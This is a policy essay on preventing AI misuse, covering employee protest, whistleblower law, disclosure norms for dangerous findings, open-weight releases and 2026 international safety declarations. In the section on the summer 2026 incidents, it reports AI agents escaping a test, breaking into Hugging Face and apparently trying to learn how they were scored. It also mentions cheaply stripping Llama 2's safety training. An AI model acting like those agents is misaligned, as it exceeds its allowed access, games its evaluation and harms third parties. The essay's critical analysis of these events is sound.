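The clearest success for AI staff came in 2018. More than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone video, because they feared the military would use the technology for drone strikes. Google soon announced that it would not continue the work. It also stayed out of a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, citing its new AI principles, as The Gradient recounts. These decisions were a real sacrifice, since the company gave up money and a powerful customer.

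However, the Pentagon found other contractors for Maven, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Boulanin and colleagues observe that Google, OpenAI and Meta are no longer reluctant to take on military work. Google's staff changed the company's conduct for about seven years, but they probably did not change what the Pentagon could do. People also disagree about whether analysing drone video for an elected government is misuse.

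Appeals to the whole industry have had less effect on developers. In March 2023 thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer announced a pause, but in 1974 biologists did stop the experiments named in Berg's letter. One reason may be that Berg and his co-signers were offering to stop their own work, while most of the 2023 signatories were asking only other people to stop. The 2023 letter did help bring AI risks to politicians' attention, and Britain held the first international AI safety summit that November.

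In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how much power they had, but they didn't use it to make the company more cautious. The board, which had a duty to put the company's mission ahead of profit, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought him back, and he returned within five days. Many of them probably believed the board had acted badly. They also stood to make a lot of money from a planned sale of shares, which the crisis had put in doubt. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who lost their seats, later argued that AI companies can't govern themselves.

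Resignations have mostly served as warnings. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on the control of future AI systems, left in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had lost out to products. OpenAI disbanded the team and set up a new safety committee on its board. It also came out that month that departing employees had risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. The publicity led OpenAI to apologise and, within weeks, release former staff from these promises.

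A resignation also removes a critic from the company. Suppose eight people on a safety team of 20 would object to a hasty release. If five of them resign in protest and the company replaces them with people who would not object, only three critics remain. Whether the five did any good depends on how much attention their departure gets, and the public may lose interest after the first few resignations.

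In AI, the strongest support for the third premise comes from cases where many employees with scarce skills made one specific demand of their own employer. If companies come to rely on AI systems for most of their programming, as they have begun to, staff will have less power to make such demands, and Avin's argument about scarce skills will weaken.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Whistleblower protection has made the most progress in law of the four ideas in the 2018 report. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They wanted companies to stop forbidding criticism, provide an anonymous way to report risks, and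 not punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported.

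The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may have to rely on the state's older law on reporting illegal acts. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Helping someone make a biological weapon would qualify. If a company knew that fraudsters were using its voice-cloning product to rob thousands of pensioners one at a time, the law would probably not protect an employee who raised concerns.

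The European Union protects more people, but only for reporting breaches of the law. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and an employer that punishes someone who has made a report has to prove that it had another reason. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has also covered people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. The European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. The directive protects disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

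Both laws make it easier to report a danger, but they can't make up for everything a whistleblower loses. Even if a company finds it hard to fire someone who has made a report, other companies can quietly decline to hire them, and few companies do this kind of work. It is too early to judge the laws' effect. California's attorney general is due to begin publishing anonymised summaries of reports in 2027, which should at least show whether anyone is using the state's new law.

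### The stories people tell about AI

The 2018 report expressed concern that the public heard mostly about a robot apocalypse or a boom from automation, and raised the question of whether dual use would make a better story. The idea of dual use has since become common among the big companies. Boulanin and colleagues found that all the major developers' published safety frameworks give priority to misuse.

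The public is less enthusiastic about AI than researchers, but has similar fears. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey of the British public. They found that 87 percent of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 percent of the public. Yet both groups picked the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Two of these largely involve deliberate misuse, so a public discussion about preventing misuse could start from a fair amount of agreement.

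O'Donovan and colleagues blame a few powerful voices for making the debate more extreme than researchers' own opinions. Only 3.4 percent of the researchers they surveyed named existential risk, such as human extinction, as their main worry, while 5.1 percent named hype. But the survey dates from the summer of 2024, before AI agents could carry out most of a network intrusion, and researchers might answer differently now. In the survey, researchers who did not think artificial general intelligence was inevitable were five times as likely to worry about hype as those who did. People who disagree this much about the future of AI are unlikely to agree on what a balanced account of it would be.

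### Who gets the blame

Critics object that appeals to individual responsibility shift blame from the people who make decisions. Executives choose the release date and investors press for growth, while the company sends its engineers to an ethics course. If criminals misuse the model, the company can blame the engineers for failing to foresee it, or blame the users. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a Responsible AI UK article by a member of the UCL survey team, warns that "misuse" can become a catch-all that obscures who is responsible, because people often don't say what kind of misuse they mean.

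The British public seems to hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do. When YouGov asked who was most to blame for an incident in which an AI system had broken into another company, between 55 and 58 percent in every age group named the AI company. Between 10 and 14 percent named the individual researchers or engineers, except among people over 65, where 21 percent did. About two thirds wanted companies to be legally liable for damage that their AI systems cause. The question was about a rogue system rather than a criminal user, so people might blame the company less in a case of misuse.

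The main reply to the objection is that blaming one person doesn't excuse another. If an engineer hides a failed safety test and an executive ignores a second one, both have done wrong. Engineers are often the first to know about a danger, and a chief executive can't act on a test result that nobody reports. The nuclear advisers' idea of safety culture also applied to managers and governments.

This reply is convincing only if staff can act on what they know. It would be unfair to blame an engineer for a launch she had no power to delay, but reasonable to expect her to report the test results accurately. The executive who read her report and launched anyway should answer for the launch.

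## Deciding what to publish, release or withhold

An executive who delays a launch or a researcher who keeps a result private prevents misuse only if criminals and hostile governments can't soon get the same thing elsewhere. The first premise is that they can't, because people who misuse AI depend on things that developers, researchers and states control. Scientists in other fields have tried to withhold dangerous results since before the Second World War, with mixed success.

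### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that neutrons turned some uranium into barium, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus was splitting. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, saw that if each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. He was afraid Germany would build one first. In February 1939 he wrote to the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that they keep quiet about any such neutrons. In March Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working in separate teams at Columbia University, found the neutrons and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay publishing their papers.

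Joliot-Curie's team had also found the new neutrons, and published in *Nature* on 18 March. He then refused a request to hold back further work. Some related American results had already come out, the request came from a few individuals rather than a scientific body, and he would have risked losing credit for the discovery. On 22 April his team published an estimate of 3.5 new neutrons for each nucleus split, more than enough for a chain reaction. Two days later the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a new explosive. The Americans had gained nothing by waiting, so they published as well.

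Physicists tried again in 1940, after *Physical Review* had published the discovery of neptunium, a step towards plutonium, and British scientists had protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin arranged for American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which decided whether to hold them. This worked much better because editors could stop a paper whatever its author wanted, so authors no longer had to trust every rival. Authors also kept their credit, since the journals recorded when each paper had arrived and printed it after the war. Glenn Seaborg's group submitted its first plutonium papers in early 1941 and published them in 1946. The German occupation of Paris also helped, because the laboratory there that had refused in 1939 was no longer publishing.

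Szilard had also persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it a good material for a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe got a discouraging result from impure graphite, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much difference withholding the measurement made, because some German physicists suspected that impurities explained Bothe's result, and the army thought purer graphite would cost too much.

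Stopping publication can itself reveal secret work. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals in a library for reactions to a discovery he had helped make. He found that the well-known American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. From this alone he concluded that they were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin. His letter was not Stalin's only warning, because Soviet spies had already reported on the British project.

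### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Both teams had American government funding and submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December the NSABB, the biosecurity board that had promoted a culture of responsibility in laboratories, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the mutations and methods.

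The plan was to give the full details only to scientists and health officials who needed them, but nobody could work out how to choose the recipients in dozens of countries and stop them from passing the details on. Fouchier had also already described his work at a conference in Malta. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised papers, which made clear, among other things, that the ferrets infected through the air with Fouchier's virus had not died. It then voted to support publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by the end of June.

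The Dutch government had meanwhile insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*, and he applied under protest. Flu researchers also voluntarily paused this kind of experiment, planning to stop for 60 days but extending the pause to a year. The pause was easier to carry out than the censorship because only a few dozen people, who knew one another, had to agree to it. By the time the board considered the papers, the teams had finished the experiments, and reviewers and editors had read the results. The fission committee had also dealt with finished papers, but in wartime, when few people questioned its right to hold them back.

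### Secrecy with a deadline

People who find flaws in software usually keep them secret only for a while. Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially made web page can take over a popular browser. Under coordinated disclosure, this is what happens next:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the browser's maker, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The maker confirms the flaw, and the two settle on a deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, normally allows 90 days.
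3. The maker writes a repair, tests it and sends it to users.
4. The researcher publishes the details, often a few weeks later so that users have time to install the repair.

If the maker misses the deadline for fixing a flaw, the researcher may publish anyway, because a company that could count on permanent silence would have little reason to spend money on a repair. Publication also lets other people check that the repair works and look for similar flaws elsewhere.

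The secret can get out early if many companies have to help. In June 2017 researchers told chip makers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in most modern processors that let one program read another's data. The companies planned to announce them on 9 January 2018. Programmers outside the group noticed odd, hurried changes to the Linux operating system and, like Flyorov, guessed the secret from other people's behaviour. The news came out six days early.

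The whole procedure assumes that somebody can repair the fault. Some findings in AI meet that condition and others don't.

| Finding | Who can repair it | Rough time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A browser flaw that an AI model discovers | The browser's maker | Days to months |
| A trick that gets forbidden help from a closed model | The developer | Days, until someone finds a variation |
| The same trick for an open-weight model | The developer, in new versions only | Existing copies stay vulnerable |
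| A weakness in widely used encryption | Everyone who uses it, if a replacement exists | Years |
| A better way to clone voices | Nobody, though banks can stop trusting voices | Years |
| A change that helps a virus spread | Nobody, though vaccine makers can prepare | Years |

If nobody can repair the fault, a 90-day deadline only delays giving attackers the details. Researchers can still warn people without giving instructions. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes how Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reversed a program that normally steers drug designs away from toxic molecules. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers published the warning but withheld the molecules and the modified program. This probably slowed anyone who wanted a ready-made list, but a competent chemist could repeat the experiment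 after reading that it worked.

### GPT-2 and the publication norms that followed

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019. The model could continue a piece of writing for several fairly convincing paragraphs, and OpenAI was worried about fake news, spam and impersonation. When it announced GPT-2 in February, it therefore released only the smallest of four versions. It put out larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics called the delay a publicity stunt or a threat to open science.

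OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model depended on other people withholding their own versions. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had tried to recreate the model, decided not to release his version after talking to OpenAI's staff. In August two graduate students at Brown University published theirs, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The episode is poor evidence about whether a delay prevents harm, because GPT-2 was too weak for its release to matter much. But it does show that a developer gains little time by withholding a model that two students can afford to copy.

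In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, studied precedents including GPT-2, the bird-flu dispute, and Meltdown and Spectre. It found that some AI researchers regarded the consequences of their work as outside their job, while others felt responsible but didn't know what to do. It made six recommendations, two each for individual researchers, research leaders and conferences. It advised researchers to report more about their work and make it normal to discuss harmful consequences. Research leaders were advised to review possible harms earlier and praise people who point them out. The Partnership also recommended that conferences consider these harms in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers, which a few conferences have since done in a mild form.

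Partnership on AI recommended that authors report, among other things, how much computing power they had used. This helps in deciding whether to withhold work, because it gives a rough idea of how many other people could repeat it. But the recommendations mostly concern how to think about a paper before publishing it, and an author who followed all of them could still be unsure whether to publish.

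Developers still release models in stages, but the process has changed. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that it would at first limit the model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. By the end of GPT-2's staged release, anyone could download the model, whereas Astra stays on OpenAI's servers, so the company can keep restrictions for as long as it likes or restore them later.

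### What Anthropic published in 2026 and what it withheld

The hardest recent decisions about disclosure have concerned encryption. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and an improved attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack because it runs in a few hours and anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret key.

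On 30 November Anthropic published a more worrying result. Its model had found an attack on some forms of lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown the work to outside cryptographers, who call themselves the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The group concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack falls far short of breaking the current US standards. The attack needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has, and even 2<sup>1000</sup> operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of those standards. The group expected others to improve the attack and recommended that organisations keep moving to the new standards, at the highest security level they can.

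Publication therefore put nobody in immediate danger. It gave organisations time to adjust and let mathematicians everywhere look for improvements and defences.

Five days later Anthropic did the opposite with different findings. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced jointly that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards.

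A repair therefore already exists, but adopting it is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that American agencies have until 2030 to convert key exchange in their most important systems, until 2031 to convert signatures, and until 2035 to finish. That is nine years, much longer than a browser maker would get to repair a flaw. The National Security Agency (NSA) also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Changing the encryption won't protect messages that have already been copied.

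The companies had good reasons to withhold the methods, since publishing them could have helped attackers years before most organisations had switched. But two companies found such weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could do the same. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Google, to a lesser extent, had also told the NSA about unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. Other developers now know that looking for weaknesses is worthwhile. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) described rumours, even before the official warnings, that AI companies were withholding discoveries about encryption.

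Telling the government first also differs from telling a browser maker, because the NSA both warns network owners, as it did on 2 December, and breaks other countries' codes. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that one never knows whether "the sword or the shield" is making the decisions there (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). A foreign government whose systems have the same weakness has to hope that the NSA would rather see it fixed than exploit it.

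The US government may want to control the research as well as the disclosure. Reuters reported in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. It also reported that the agency was considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see important findings first. VandeHei was less sure that all three had stopped. The NSA disputes the reports (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

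The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing discovery. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust a cipher only after many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers with no such company agree with her. Her argument also applies to failed attacks. CIRG asked AI companies to share which attacks they had tried and which systems had resisted them, but a company that has stopped looking for attacks will have no results to share.

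One argument for a pause is that a spy can't steal an attack that nobody has developed, and intelligence officials were reportedly worried that China would take the companies' work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, thinks stopping the three companies gains between a few months and a year or two, and guesses that Chinese developers would need about 12 months to make the same discoveries. Another commentator quoted there guesses six to nine. During a pause, however, defenders don't learn what is about to break. The delay seems worth this drawback only if organisations use it to replace their encryption, and without details many will find it hard to justify the expense to their managers.

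### Open-weight models

A cryptographic method can stay secret for a time because only a few people know it. Developers who release a model's weights make a larger decision, because they give away all of its abilities, including ones that nobody has discovered yet.

There are good reasons to publish a model's weights. Outsiders can examine the model's internals, look for hidden flaws and repeat an experiment years later. Users of a closed model see only its answers, and the company can change it at any time. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company. People who speak a language too small to interest a big developer can train the model on it themselves. Open models also protect users from the few firms at the frontier, which can raise prices, drop a product or follow a government's orders. Anthropic and OpenAI are now strengthening safeguards that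 stop their models from helping to develop attacks on common encryption. This may be wise, but a cryptographer in Brazil who needs such a model to test a bank's security had no say in the decision. And if only a few companies and governments had powerful AI, everyone else would find it much harder to resist them if they misused it.

Defenders of openness also argue that we should count only the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with search engines and existing models. This is reasonable for a single release. But if a developer publishes a slightly better model every month, each may add little potential for harm over the one before, even though the twelfth adds a great deal over what was available a year earlier.

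The case against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can take them back. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues reported that they had undone the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The comparison with open-source software is misleading. Maintainers of an open-source program can fix a flaw by sending a repair to every user who wants one, but a criminal doesn't want a model's safeguards repaired and will keep the old copy.

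Developers can make a model's safeguards harder to remove by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering out text related to biological threats. The resulting models resisted substantial attempts to teach them the missing knowledge and lost little of their other abilities, though they could still use such information if a user supplied it. Filtering is promising for specialised knowledge about pathogens, but it would probably work much less well for hacking, because a model that writes and repairs software well has already learned most of what an intruder needs.

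Both sides of the debate over open models have a point, and whether to release a model may depend on timing. Most of the benefits of open models, such as privacy and independent research, don't require the most capable model available. The worst risks come from abilities that defenders have not yet had time to prepare for.

### What a lag of some months buys

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. The gap is larger in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months that October (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

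How much this helps depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose a new closed model can find a certain kind of flaw, and defenders immediately start using it to find and repair such flaws in their own systems. Let h be the number of months they take to repair half of the systems that are still flawed. If an open model can find the same flaws L months later, the share of those systems still exposed is 2<sup>−L/h</sup>. The repair times below are invented.

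| Time to repair half | Exposed after 3 months | Exposed after 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month, as with automatic updates | 13% | 1% |
| 6 months, as with hospital equipment | 71% | 47% |
| 24 months, as with a change of encryption | 92% | 83% |

A lag of six and a half months is therefore very valuable to people whose software updates itself but of little use to anyone changing their encryption. The figures are also optimistic. If defenders get access two months after the model is ready, a three-month lag leaves them one month, and even the fastest group would have half its systems exposed. Some attackers won't wait for an open model, because they can buy access to a closed one from an illegal reseller or steal its weights.

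OpenAI announced Astra's "critical" rating on 1 September 2026. If Epoch AI's gap between leading and downloadable models holds, anyone will be able to download a model with similar hacking skills by about April 2027, perhaps with its safeguards already removed. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in August that organisations have only months to prepare. These companies have a commercial interest in the warning because they sell some of the defences, but the April 2027 estimate supports it.

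So the first premise is true for a limited time, and for some harms that time has passed. Voice-cloning tools are already free to download, so a developer that withholds a new one does little to hinder fraudsters. With hacking, restraint by the leading companies still gives defenders several months. Developers of open-weight models could extend that period by waiting. If they held back a model for three months after it was ready, a three-month lag would become six, and the exposed share would fall from 13 to 2 percent for systems that update automatically and from 71 to 50 percent for hospital equipment. Researchers and small firms would have to use a slightly older model. Every developer of a comparable open model would also have to wait, because one refusal is enough to end such an arrangement, as Szilard found in 1939.

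## Common principles proposed for AI developers and governments

A developer that holds back an open-weight model gains little if its rivals publish theirs, so it needs some reason to expect the same restraint from them. Since 2019, governments and companies have tried to provide that reason by making public promises. They made several more in autumn 2026, after AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other companies' systems. The new texts largely agree on testing and incident reporting, but the United States and China were absent when leaders signed them.

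### From the OECD to Seoul

In 2019 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted principles calling for AI to be safe, fair, transparent and accountable. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that frontier AI could cause serious harm and that they should work on the risks together. The United States signed, as did China, according to the list of signatories in Computer Weekly. Governments could accept either text without changing what they were already doing.

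The G7 countries came closer to a norm in October 2023 with the Hiroshima code of conduct, a list of eleven actions for organisations that build advanced AI. Under the code, they should test their systems before and after release, publish what the systems can and can't do, guard against theft and share information about incidents. They should also not develop or deploy AI in ways that enable criminal misuse. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every capable model, so each company has to judge how much misuse is acceptable. Companies report on their own progress in a questionnaire. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, for example, a company could answer "yes" when asked whether it used incident reports to identify risks.

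At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, made more specific promises. Four others joined later. Each promised to decide what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, publish a plan for staying below that level, and hold back a model if it could not. The companies set a deadline of February 2025 for the plans, so outsiders could check whether they appeared, but each company chose its own risk limit.

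### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The independent evaluator METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026) reported that models from several developers had reached outside systems during tests.

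On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for binding national rules. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments" (The Star, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Later that month 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned against a "race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner, *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, 2026).

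These incidents were mostly failures of control rather than misuse. But if an agent can escape a test environment, a criminal can also use it to break into a bank's systems. Some of the same precautions help against both control failures and misuse.

### What leaders and companies proposed in the autumn

The first joint text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), came out on 21 September and carries the names of leaders or ministers from 20 countries and of the president of the European Commission. They called on companies to test models before release and give qualified outsiders enough access to evaluate them. They also wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when AI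 reached certain levels of capability.

The leaders wanted companies' testing to be "mandatory", but only governments can require it, and the signatories did not promise to do so. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries a day later and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute called the proposed institution an excellent first step. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, also asked for binding oversight and immediate limits on using AI to build better AI, and warned governments not to shield the companies from liability.

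On 23 September several experts and executives briefed members of the UN Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe. He also proposed common standards for measuring risk and secure channels for warning governments and infrastructure operators about new weaknesses.

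Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States would also need common tests for misuse and loss of control, and ways to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, wanted companies to share full records of what their AI agents had done. He thought the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, and recommended more use of open-source tools.

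French President Emmanuel Macron then hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced the Paris Declaration. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, Japan, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch version also names verification as an urgent priority, but the same sentence in the Canadian version omits the word. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported the next day that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed.

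Under the Paris Declaration, developers must be able to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. They also promise to disclose the models' abilities and known risks. Their promise to support outside evaluation is weaker, since it applies only where evaluation is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements. A company could therefore keep that promise without changing its practices. The parties agree to publish evaluation results in a standard format, leaving out sensitive findings, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

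The declaration is weakest on open-weight models. Developers acknowledge that people remove safeguards from these models but make no specific promise about it. The declaration also sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it was too weak. Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they can sell in a market. That would give reluctant developers a reason to sign, but not necessarily to do more than the vague wording requires.

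On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit in Bridgetown. Its Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in poorer countries' ability to use and test AI. Guterres also called on states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models.

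Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes her saying that this "has to be a condition of the sale". Cutting off access could stop a hosted model from working in Barbados, but it would not stop an attacker in another country.

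| Proposal | Asked of developers | Asked of states | Who signed and who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | Test before release and allow independent evaluation | Coordinate standards, share incident reports, explore a new institution | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission at first; not the US, China, Britain, France, Japan or India |
| Security Council briefing, 23 September | Build only what they can show to be safe; report incidents; share agents' records | Ban AI for biological weapons, agree on tests and definitions, verify commitments | Individual speakers' proposals, with no signatures |
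| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Disclose risks, support evaluation where appropriate, be able to shut models down | Build a common evaluation framework, clarify liability, protect whistleblowers | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list; not the US, China, Google or Meta |
| Bridgetown summit, 23 November | Invest in poorer countries' AI capacity | Invest as well, and negotiate a risk framework within a year | The summit issued the Call to Action; the framework was Guterres's proposal |

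The United States and China both supported the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which required almost nothing. Neither country supports the newer texts, which are more specific, though the US treasury secretary took part in the Paris discussions.

### Three possible norms

Diplomats could turn these proposals into norms by agreeing on who is bound, what they must do, how others would detect a breach, what would happen after one, and who has to join for the norm to work.

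Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would add little to states' duties, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids them to make such weapons. It would require more of developers, who would have to train their models to refuse such requests, look for customers who split a forbidden project into harmless-looking pieces, and report those they found.

A state's breach would be about as hard to detect as the Soviet programme was, because a secret laboratory looks the same from outside whether or not it uses AI. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system (Fluegel, Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The proposal lacked detail, according to The Trench, a disarmament blog. A developer's breach would be easier to detect, because outside testers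 could ask its model for forbidden help. A guilty state might face a complaint to the Security Council, where some of the most likely suspects have a veto, while a developer would face bad publicity and perhaps a fine.

Every developer of a sufficiently capable model would have to join, since an attacker could use the model of any developer that had not. Getting states to sign would be easier than getting them to comply. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, says that Russia, China and North Korea still develop biological weapons, and wants to deny their researchers access to the most capable models. If he is right, governments could sign a ban they were already breaking. The ban would still be worth having for its effect on developers.

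A norm of testing before release would apply to developers whose models exceed some threshold, often one based on the computing power used in training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals with thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. By common estimates, the lowest is roughly what GPT-2 needed, so it would have covered the two students who recreated that model in 2019. The highest would mostly affect large companies.

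Developers would also have to know which dangers to test for, how much access to give outside testers, and which results should stop a release. Without a rule on that last point, a company could find that its model helps novices make a virus and still release it without breaking its promise to test.

Requiring companies to publish a report on the day of release would make missing tests obvious, but bad tests would be harder to spot. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science, in which rewording a question can noticeably change the result. A model that cannot answer hard questions about pathogens is probably safe in that respect, but one that can may still be little help to a novice in a laboratory.

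If a developer breaches the norm, governments could block its model. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that they should be able to do this when a model presents unacceptable risks (Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*). Blocking a release would remove the profit from it, which would deter developers much more than criticism does. The norm would need to include frontier companies and the makers of the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese. It would also need a rule about safe testing, because the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, before a promise that applied only at release would have taken effect.

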